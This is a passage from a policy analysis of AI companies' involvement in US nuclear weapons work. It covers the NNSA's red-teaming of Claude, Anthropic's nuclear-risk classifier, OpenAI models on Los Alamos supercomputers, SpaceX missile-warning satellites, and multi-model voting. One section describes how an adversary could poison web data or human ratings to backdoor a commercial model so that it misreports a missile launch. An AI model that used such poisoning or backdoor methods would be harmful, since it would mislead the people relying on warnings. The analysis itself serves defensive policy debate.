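Commercial training may have made the models more cautious. Companies commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines and its efforts to spare civilians when it did strike. He cannot confirm this because he has no access to the details of OpenAI's training. If he is right, a government that removed this training to get a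 more obedient model could end up with a more dangerous one. The Pentagon has shown interest in more obedient models by asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

A more specific complaint against companies is that they keep their training secret. Jensen and colleagues could measure how the eight models differed but not explain why, because the developers do not disclose their data and methods. Touchent adds that providers can change an online model without notice, so his results may already be out of date. A government that built its own model would have full access to its training and control over its updates. It could also require a supplier to provide much of this access and control by contract.

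A supplier's nationality did not predict how its model behaved. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often. ERNIE, also Chinese, did so least often of all the models, including the American ones. A ban on Chinese suppliers may still be a sensible protection against sabotage, but it would be a poor way to choose restrained models.

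Limiting what AI may be used for fits this evidence better than excluding companies. A rule against language models recommending or ranking nuclear options would cover the task these experiments tested, whoever built the model. It would not restrict software that matches radar tracks, about which wargames provide almost no evidence.

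## AI companies working with the nuclear weapons laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic also work with the American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. Some of this work uses commercial models for weapons research. The rest is an effort by Anthropic and the NNSA, which oversees these laboratories, to keep people from using chatbots to learn how to build a nuclear bomb. If a ban on companies also ended that effort, it would reduce the danger it was meant to address but increase the risk of someone learning to build a bomb this way.

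### Why a company cannot run the test alone

Anthropic can largely find out for itself whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it helped. The company published the ratings.

It cannot do the same for nuclear weapons because of the law on restricted data, a category of secret nuclear information that Congress created in 1946 and that still exists. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it can be restricted no matter who produced it, even if that person never saw a secret document.

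In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine whose reporter had deduced from open sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a private person's deductions.

The definition of restricted data seems to cover an AI model's deductions too. If a model combined publicly known physics into a bomb design, an Anthropic employee without a security clearance could not tell whether the design would work. Someone who knew the real designs could tell, but if the model was right, an ordinary company computer would now hold restricted data. Testing whether a model can produce a working design therefore requires cleared staff who know the secrets and a computer that the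 government has approved for storing them.

### From testing Claude to building a classifier

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They tried to make the model misbehave to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. A pilot that ran until February 2025 extended the tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

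Anthropic later described the project but gave no results from these tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude ever produced anything dangerous.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that someone may be trying to develop a weapon rather than just asking about reactors, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it. The team used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

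The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

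In this testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons development and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

The figures also reveal roughly what was in the test. All the errors were missed weapons prompts. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of those prompts, and its errors came to 3.8 per cent of the whole set. The share of weapons prompts in the set was therefore:

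3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 per cent

In a set of 300, about 220 prompts would have been about weapons and only 80 harmless. A perfect score on those 80 is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of getting all 80 right.

Dangerous conversations are much rarer in real traffic than they were in the test. As an invented example, suppose that Claude's users have a million conversations on nuclear subjects and that 100 of these are real attempts to get help with a weapon. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would catch about 95 of the attempts but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. Missile-warning systems have the same difficulty, but the consequences here are much milder, because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's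 time or annoys a physics student.

Anthropic has run the classifier experimentally on part of Claude's traffic. It produced false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

The classifier also flagged dangerous prompts that Anthropic's own testers sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running, which made it a fair blind test. This is the only successful detection that Anthropic described in any detail, and it did not involve a real attempt to build a weapon.

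### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company hoped other developers would build similar classifiers with the NNSA, but they are not required to.

Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in Anthropic's safety rules. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It rewrote the rules in February 2026, and the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Weapons development appears only as one example of a field where automated research could be dangerous. The policy does not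 state that the work with the NNSA has ended.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, focuses on the same dangers and explains how the company chose them. Anthropic looked for harms that are both large and likely, and to which AI clearly contributes beyond what other technologies already make possible. It gave lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare.

Nuclear terrorism may fail those last two tests. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply. If that is why Anthropic left nuclear terrorism out, the company now seems to regard the danger as less urgent than its 2025 announcements suggested.

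### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI's main project with the weapons laboratories is at Los Alamos. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer with Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado was running the o3 model by August, and researchers from the NNSA's other laboratories could use it too.

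One use of Venado is to study how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so scientists rely on experiments and computer simulations to judge whether the old plutonium in its warheads will still work. Research on Venado also covers safeguards against biological threats, according to ExecutiveGov.

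OpenAI described a more ambitious purpose: supporting the laboratory's efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to The Washington Times (2025). The laboratory hoped for help with threat detection, cybersecurity, disease prevention and basic science. "Threat detection" could mean many things, and these announcements do not connect it to the satellites and radars that warn of a missile attack.

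When Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security, it said it had also made Claude available to about 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another warhead design laboratory. It later joined the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to combine advanced AI with the supercomputers and experimental data of the country's 17 national laboratories, most of which do not work on weapons.

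The programme does include weapons engineering, however. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle it had developed under the Genesis Mission with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency said these methods had sharply reduced the time and cost of going from design to flight test.

### How close this work comes to a launch decision

None of these projects is decision support. The table shows how each one relates to a decision on nuclear use.

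| Project | Type of work | Connection with a decision to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Claude for nuclear secrets | Preventing the spread of weapons | None |
| The nuclear classifier | Preventing the spread of weapons | None |
| OpenAI's models on Venado | Stockpile science and other security research | Indirect, through judgements about whether warheads work |
| Claude at Livermore | General help for researchers | Indirect at most, depending on what the researchers use it for |
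| Aires Tide | Weapons engineering | None in a crisis, though it could affect which weapons exist later |

Of the laboratories' work, stockpile science has the strongest connection to decisions about nuclear weapons. If a model led scientists to overestimate how long a plutonium core lasts, a president might one day rely on warheads that would fail. But scientists study ageing over months and years and can check a model's conclusion against measurements of the metal, whereas an officer with a missile warning has only minutes.

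The use of OpenAI's models on Venado is therefore weak evidence that they are inside the nuclear command system. If a company bid for work on missile warning, a safe record in plutonium research would be equally weak evidence that its model was fit for the job, because that record would show almost nothing about how often the model raises false alarms.

### Khlaaf's criticism and the replies

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticised the classifier in October 2025. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier has nothing to protect.

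Her argument also makes the NNSA's tests harder to interpret. If the testers obtained no secrets from Claude, its safeguards may have worked, or the model may have contained no secrets to reveal.

The best reply is that a model might deduce a secret it has never read, as the reporter for *The Progressive* did. This depends on how well models reason, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is better than its predecessors at novel scientific reasoning, but the experts who tested it on biological weapons found that it rarely came up with new ideas. Anthropic's account of the classifier contains no example of Claude deducing a nuclear weapons secret.

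Anthropic presents the classifier mainly as a precaution. It argues that developers need to watch for dangerous nuclear knowledge as models become more capable, and that this is hard for a private company to do alone. The NNSA set out in 2024 to learn whether people could misuse the models. Both are good reasons to keep testing, even if Claude has so far turned out to know nothing dangerous, but they do not show that the classifier has prevented anything.

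Critics, including Khlaaf, also object that these partnerships give lightly regulated companies access to sensitive nuclear knowledge. The NNSA can answer this objection fairly well for the classifier, because it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs without sharing the underlying secrets. Anthropic still has to protect the list, because it could help someone avoid detection.

Contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories, so private firms have for decades held much more sensitive knowledge than an AI company would gain from working with them. But unlike Honeywell, which operates Sandia, an AI company also sells a chatbot to the public, and secret documents or scientists' questions could end up in the training data of a commercial model. The model on the Venado supercomputer runs on the laboratory's classified network, which is much safer than sending the laboratory's questions to OpenAI.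 A contract would still need to bar the company's engineers from taking records away when they service or update the model.

### Anthropic's laboratory work after February 2026

When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February 2026, Claude was available throughout Livermore and in use at Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A week later, an NNSA spokesperson confirmed that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and every use of the company's technology, Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The NNSA also paused the work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

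Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order in March, so the laboratories could use Claude again but did not have to. It is unclear whether they resumed using it, or whether the pause had included the joint work on nuclear safeguards.

The existing classifier could keep running without the NNSA because it checks conversations on Anthropic's own service. Improving it would be harder, because Anthropic would have no access to new warning signs based on classified knowledge and nobody with the right clearance would be testing its newer models. The tests Axios described in 2024 covered Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far less capable than Mythos 5.1.

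The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it put at risk a safeguard for nuclear information that a different agency had spent more than a year developing. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company could also withdraw from it during a dispute.

### What a general exclusion would remove

The harm from excluding companies depends on which work the ban covers. A ban on all nuclear work would end the NNSA's cooperation with AI developers, and the safeguards argument is a good reason to oppose it. A law that only kept companies out of missile warning and advice to the president would not affect the tests or the classifier, so the safeguards argument is no reason to let OpenAI or Anthropic supply decision support.

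The government could do some of the testing without AI companies. NNSA staff could download a model whose weights are public and question it on a classified computer. They could not do this with Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. They could use an ordinary Claude account, but a question based on a real warhead design would itself reveal some classified information.

Ordinary users also get a version of Claude that refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. For some of its biological tests, Anthropic used a version without the usual safeguards. The NNSA would need a similar version to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, and only the developer could provide it.

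The government could build its own classifier but would have difficulty using it. The NNSA knows the warning signs better than Anthropic does and could hire people to train the software, but the conversations it would need to check are on Anthropic's computers. If the government ran the classifier itself, it would be monitoring the private conversations of everyone who uses Claude, most of whom have done nothing suspicious.

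The NNSA also relies on companies for some of its classified computing. In June 2026 it announced a new cloud system for secret and restricted data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). Replacing Amazon would take time and money, but it would be easier than replacing Anthropic's part in the classifier, because the government already runs its own supercomputers.

Congress could protect the testing by requiring developers of the most capable models to give the NNSA a copy, including a version without safeguards, before public release. The NNSA would test the copy on its own classified computers and tell the developer what needed fixing, as far as secrecy allowed. Such a law could coexist with a complete ban on companies' AI in nuclear command.

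Testing before release would be especially important for models with public weights. Once people have downloaded such a model, they can run it without any classifier, and neither the developer nor the NNSA can take it back.

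## Missile warning from privately owned satellites

A company that owned the satellites that detect an attack could influence a nuclear decision without supplying any AI model. In 2025 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, reportedly proposed a missile-tracking network that the US government would pay to use but would not own. The military has since signed large satellite contracts with SpaceX, and it says the government will own and operate at least one of the resulting networks.

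### Why tracking missiles takes so many satellites

Most of the infrared satellites that give the first warning of a launch orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, where each can see roughly 40 per cent of the Earth's surface. A handful can therefore watch for launches almost everywhere. But a long-range missile's engine burns for only a few minutes, and the warhead is much fainter as it then coasts through space. Software can predict where an ordinary warhead will land, but a hypersonic weapon can change course on the way.

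Satellites in low orbits are close enough to follow these fainter objects, but they don't stay overhead for long. One that is 1,000 kilometres up crosses the sky from horizon to horizon in less than 20 minutes, and an intercontinental missile can fly for half an hour. Several satellites therefore have to follow the missile in turn and send their data through a shared network. Software combines the data into one track, which command posts use to assess the attack. If the software fails to match the data from two satellites, it may show one missile as two.

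Only companies have built satellites by the thousands. SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000, while governments had fewer than 500 in orbit during the 1990s, according to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Most of SpaceX's satellites carry internet traffic for Starlink, but the company also sells a military version called Starshield. Its uses include early missile warning, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

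### The subscription proposal

President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025. That April, Stone and Taylor reported for Reuters that SpaceX, Palantir and the drone maker Anduril had proposed a network of 400 to more than 1,000 satellites to detect and track missiles. SpaceX wanted to build the "custody layer", which would also determine whether a missile was heading for the United States. That judgment is part of attack assessment, so the proposal covered much more than a communications link.

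Under SpaceX's proposal, the government would have paid a subscription for access. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that this wouldn't break any rules and might be faster than normal procurement, but that the government could lose control over the system's price and development. General Michael Guetlein, who now directs Golden Dome, was discussing whether SpaceX should own and operate its part. The alternatives were for the government to own and operate the system itself, or to own it and pay contractors to run it.

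Musk replied "This is not true" on X, his social network, without saying which part he disputed. The three companies had not answered Reuters' questions. The report relied on unnamed sources. Later contracts did not include a subscription, but that does not show the sources were wrong, because they had described a proposal.

Congress then restricted subscriptions in the fiscal 2026 defence act. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on privatized or subscription-based missile defense intercept capabilities*, the armed forces must own and operate any system that shoots missiles down, and they may not pay a subscription to intercept a target. But the Pentagon may still buy "threat tracking" and "early warning" as commercial services, provided they do not directly involve commanding or carrying out an interception. The law therefore allows a subscription to the part that SpaceX had reportedly offered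 to build, although Tech Policy Press interpreted the provision as an apparent rebuff to SpaceX and other companies.

The same law reserves the decision to intercept a missile for federal officials and members of the armed forces. It does not settle whether an officer who switches on an automatic defence in advance has made that decision. Emil Michael, who put the missile question to Anthropic, favours such automation when only 90 seconds remain, according to The Republic. The judgement that a missile attack is under way matters more for nuclear retaliation, and the law does not reserve that judgement for officials.

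### What the military bought

In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.29 billion for the backbone of its Space Data Network, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027. The network will carry data from missile-warning sensors to interceptors, among other data, according to The Watch. Under an earlier version of the project, the government would have owned more than 480 satellites and a contractor would have operated them, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A military spokesperson now says the government will own and operate the backbone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Gives SpaceX $2.29 Billion for ‘Backbone’ of New Data Network*.

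SpaceX still has considerable influence over the network. In September the Space Force gave it "architectural design authority", according to SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority for $2.29 Billion Space Data* (2026). Such authority may let a company make it easier or harder for competitors to connect.

A larger SpaceX contract, worth $4.16 billion, is for satellites that track airborne targets. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* gives 2028 as the date for the first constellation but does not specify who will own it. These satellites are not a substitute for the ones that follow warheads through space.

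The military divided other parts of the work among more companies. In July the Space Development Agency ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites from two companies for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*, 2026). SpaceX was also among 12 companies that won contracts for prototype interceptors (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX, Anduril Among Companies to Win Golden Dome Contracts*, 2026). A year earlier, Reuters' sources had expected SpaceX to stay out of the weapons part of the programme.

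### Who writes the command software

A consortium of nine companies is building Golden Dome's command software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. Guetlein calls the software a "glue layer" because it connects radars, other sensors and missile batteries that different services already run. Defense Daily's *Guetlein Names Golden Dome C2 Primes, Adds $10 Billion To Total Cost* lists Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman as the prime contractors.

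A Pentagon spokesperson also named Anduril, Palantir, Aalyria, Swoop and Scale, according to Potomac Officers Club. The list was incomplete and did not include SpaceX, but people familiar with the matter had said the company would join the group, according to Fortune (2026). If it does, SpaceX will help write the software that interprets data carried by a network it designed.

In March 2026 Guetlein said a live demonstration had shown the software was "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems. The programme's first large tests also concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Military leaders want AI to have a key role in the command system, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports.

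Golden Dome is a missile defence programme, and nothing above shows that its software will supply data to the nuclear warning system. But commanders would have good reason to share its missile tracks, because a track that helps an interceptor find a missile would also help a president judge an attack. If they did, an error in the software could affect both the interception and the president's judgment.

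### What Musk's decisions did in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones. Starlink did not work there, and Elon Musk refused an emergency request to switch it on.

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage. He corrected this in September 2023, after Musk said SpaceX had deactivated nothing. Musk argued that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said American sanctions barred the company from providing service in Crimea without government approval.

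A second case is more disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. Its sources said troops lost communications as they advanced. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The Crimean case is the stronger evidence because Musk confirmed that he had refused. He may have been right to fear escalation, but he was a company owner deciding whether an army could use its communications in an attack. A satellite network's operator can stop service to a region at any time, whereas Anthropic could not switch off an installed model.

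Neither case shows that SpaceX would refuse the US military. Ukraine was a foreign customer that did not own the network, whereas the US government accounts for roughly a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor. Refusing during an attack on the United States would ruin the company. A dispute during a slower crisis is easier to imagine, for example if Musk thought extending coverage over another country would provoke a war.

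### Do more satellites make warning safer?

A large network is harder to destroy. If a country has five warning satellites and an enemy disables two, it may lose sight of an entire region. If it has 500 in low orbits and loses 20, the others will soon pass over the gaps. Shaw and colleagues collected expected benefits of commercial technology from 32 experts, including greater resilience and more confidence in warnings.

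The second benefit depends on how the network combines its sensors. In an invented example, 500 satellites each have a 0.001 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given period. They work in 250 pairs, and each pair watches a different area. The network's chance of a false alarm then depends greatly on its rule for raising an alarm.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in the network |
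|---|---|
| One satellite is enough | 0.5% |
| Both satellites in a pair must agree, and their errors are independent | 0.0000025% |
| Both must agree, but 1 in 100 of their errors is shared | 0.0025% |

Under the first rule, adding satellites makes false alarms more common. Requiring satellites to agree works much better, but as with NORAD's sensors, it depends on their errors being independent, and satellites from one factory that run the same software will probably share some errors. If that software misread the rising moon, as NORAD's system did in 1960, every satellite that could see the moon might raise the same false alarm.

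Satellites in low orbits are also vulnerable to debris, however many there are. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Buried Deep in SpaceX's Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning to prospective investors that an attack on a satellite could "trigger a cascading collision event" and make its orbits unusable for a long time. Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But the debris would also threaten government satellites in those orbits.

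Military use can also make civilian satellites targets. The Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN committee in October 2022 that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine could be legitimate targets for retaliation. If a network used this way also carried nuclear warnings, Washington might take an attack on it as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if Russia only wanted to interrupt an army's internet connection. Using separate government satellites for nuclear warnings would reduce this risk, provided Russia could tell them from the commercial ones.

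### One owner and many businesses

SpaceX's structure gives Elon Musk unusual power. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that Musk will control shareholder votes and the election of the board. Semafor puts his share of the votes at 85 per cent. Outside shareholders could not overrule him if they considered one of his decisions about Starlink reckless.

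Musk's other businesses can also cause trouble for the satellites. When he defied Brazilian court orders to suspend accounts on X, the country's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Brazil eventually seized $3.3 million from Starlink and X. SpaceX did not own X at the time, but it does now. A foreign court would find it much harder to disrupt an American military network, though a dispute could still affect ground stations or commercial capacity abroad.

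A subscription would add a commercial danger, because SpaceX could raise the price once the military depended on the service.

### Ownership, competition and guarantees

Government ownership gives officials the right to decide where a network operates, but they also need their own staff to run it. If company employees send the commands to the satellites, the company's owner can still tell them to stop. The Space Force's promise to operate the data backbone itself is therefore an improvement on the earlier plan.

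Owning the satellites gives the government less protection when they need replacing. Satellites in low orbits typically last about five years, so the government has to keep buying and launching new ones. SpaceX has a near-monopoly on American launches, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Gives SpaceX $4.2B for Satellites to Track Airborne Targets*. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026) reports that the company won another $1.6 billion in July to launch sensing and targeting satellites on 18 rockets. A government-owned network could shrink within a few years if SpaceX stopped launching, although the military would have time to respond.

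Using several suppliers would reduce that dependence and make shared errors less likely. The Space Force is paying Amazon, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Rocket Lab and York Space Systems to test connections to the data backbone and develop satellites that link the backbone with other networks. In Space Systems Command's *Space Force invests in resilient multi-vendor architecture to build next-gen Space Data*, Colonel Ryan Frazier said older methods had "locked the government into single-source vendors for decades".

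SpaceX has so far received much more than the other companies. The five companies share $60 million, less than 3 per cent of SpaceX's award for the backbone. According to Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards*, Rocket Lab, STR and an unnamed company share $615 million for tracking airborne targets, about 15 per cent of what SpaceX received for the same work. A second supplier also cannot help during a missile attack unless its satellites are already in orbit and watching the right place.

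Contract guarantees are cheaper. A contract could forbid SpaceX from reducing coverage or changing software without written approval from a named officer, and require it to give the government priority over commercial customers. But under SpaceX's "other transaction" agreements for the backbone and for tracking airborne targets, the government may have only the remedies it negotiated, and any damages would be paid long after an attack. Trump's rule against vendors disabling AI systems might cover software that interprets the tracks, but whether it covers the satellites is less clear.

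| Danger | Government ownership and operation | Several suppliers | Contract guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cuts coverage in a crisis | Strong protection | Good, if other satellites already cover the area | Weak during an attack, better in a slow crisis |
| Satellites share a design fault | None by itself | Good, if the designs really differ | Some, if the contract requires independent tests |
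| The company raises its price | Partial, because replacements are still needed | Good | Good until the contract ends |
| An enemy attacks the network | Little | Some | None |

The government should at least operate the satellites that supply nuclear warning, because this is the only one of these remedies that prevents the company from deciding to cut coverage. It should then buy from a second supplier whose sensors and software differ enough to expose the first supplier's mistakes. Contract guarantees are adequate for commercial data that officers use only as an extra check, since officers would still have a warning system if they lost those data in a crisis.

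## Proposals to separate companies from nuclear systems or bring them in on conditions

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized Anthropic's nuclear classifier, has also argued for building military AI separately from commercial AI. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) examines the military use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The paper is about intelligence, surveillance and targeting, but its main argument also applies to missile warning.

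### The case for separate military models

The argument has five steps:

1. The buyer of a safety-critical military system must be able to trace its parts and the people who worked on them, to be sure that nobody has tampered with it.
2. Nobody can do this for a commercial foundation model. The developer gathers training data from across the web and relies on many workers to label data and rate the model's answers.
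3. An enemy can exploit both. It can plant false material on websites that developers are likely to copy, or use a worker to feed the model misleading ratings. Either could create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger.
4. The military cannot reliably repair such a model afterwards. It can train the model further and add filters, but researchers keep finding ways around these protections.
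5. The military may therefore need models that owe nothing to commercial ones.

Suppose an enemy publishes thousands of web pages describing one of its missiles as a civilian space rocket. A language model trained on those pages might later summarise an attack as a routine launch. Testers who did not know about the trick would have little reason to check for it.

The paper quotes a similar warning from the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon has since put commercial models from several suppliers on its classified networks.

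Khlaaf and colleagues write only that separation "may be necessary" and ask governments to find out first whether purely military models are feasible and more accurate. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from them. The AI Now Institute, which published the paper, states more firmly in a summary that separate systems "will be necessary".

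The AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense* proposes separating models rather than companies. It distinguishes models that firms have already trained on commercial data from "military-exclusive commercial models". Northrop Grumman could therefore meet the proposal's terms by training a new model on the Air Force's sensor recordings, provided it kept a record of every recording and every engineer involved.

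None of the main proposals from researchers, legislators or policy institutes would keep all private companies out of nuclear work. Even the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the closest American precedent for such a ban, let contractors run the government's plants.

Separation would be expensive and might produce worse models. A general model is useful because it has learned from an enormous range of text, and a defence ministry could not easily assemble a traceable collection of the same size. The best reply is that much nuclear work does not need a general model. Software that matches radar tracks to infrared readings does not need training data from the web, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite evidence that narrow models can do better at a given task. But drafting a briefing does require broad knowledge of language, so for that task the government would have to accept the commercial model's risks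 or leave the drafting to its staff.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's invitation to industry

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants more contact with companies. Shaw and colleagues wrote its November 2025 report after interviewing 32 specialists, including a former head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration and two retired admirals. They call the report "not a consensus product", so any interviewee may disagree with parts of it.

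Shaw and colleagues first recommend that Congress create a national commission on nuclear security innovation. They model it on an earlier AI commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former deputy defense secretary Bob Work. In 2021 that commission urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Shaw and colleagues credit it with the "human in the loop" promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

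The second recommendation is a set of incentives for companies, including a unit to bring commercial technology into the nuclear weapons complex quickly and an "accelerator" modelled on the Space Development Agency. The argument is that the United States expects to spend between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion on nuclear modernisation, much of it on replacing Cold War designs, while companies now lead in many of the relevant technologies.

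Speed is a poor goal for software that helps to judge whether an attack is real. The proposal makes more sense for protecting people in the nuclear forces from online manipulation, one of the report's main concerns, because those threats change quickly. The venture investor Ray Rothrock, one of the interviewees, helped to fund the study.

A warning from one of the report's interviewees supports the sceptics. The interviewee pointed out that a president facing an attack would already be choosing from a few prepared options under extreme time pressure. A language model could instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing on those options, and the president might assume that subordinates had put a lot of thought into it, because a long, careful document used to be some evidence of long, careful work. Shanahan's rule that staff disclose any use of generative AI would correct that false impression,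 but it would not give the president time to check the content.

### Would several models be safer than one?

Shaw and colleagues also describe a "multi-model rule" for early warning. Several distinct models would assess the evidence and vote, so that one model's error could not on its own produce a false warning.

Suppose three models each give the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them happen to fail together:

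3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent

If the models always fail on the same cases, voting does not reduce errors, and the majority is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The next table shows the cases between these extremes.

| Share of each model's errors that come from a cause common to all three | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| One in ten | 0.12% |
| Half | 0.51% |
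| All | 1% |

A common cause behind only a tenth of the errors makes the majority about four times as likely to be wrong.

The error rates also depend on the voting rule. If all three models had to agree before the system raised an alarm, independent errors would cause a false alarm in only one case in a million. But any one model could then block a genuine warning, so the system would miss about 3 per cent of attacks.

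Exam-style tests suggest that models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

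Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. A government that bought the best models from three suppliers might therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expected.

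The 60 per cent figure does not fit into the table above because it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while the table depends on how often both are wrong. If the only question is a yes-or-no one, whether an attack is under way, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives better evidence of joint failure. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If each model had missed half the questions at random, the chance of all of them missing even one question in common would have been far below one in a million. Errors coincide partly because some questions are harder than others. In a few cases, nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed.

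Bad data could have the same effect on a warning system. Three excellent models given the messages that NORAD's faulty chip corrupted in June 1980 might all have reported an attack. A vote would be more useful if the systems voting used different sensors and methods. For example, a neural network could examine infrared images while a conventional program calculated flight paths from radar data.

These studies used exam questions and models that are now old, so they cannot give an error rate for missile warning. The Air Force could measure one by running the candidate models on the same recorded launches and counting how often they fail on the same ones. It should do this before treating models from three contracts as independent sources of judgment.

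### Limits on the technology

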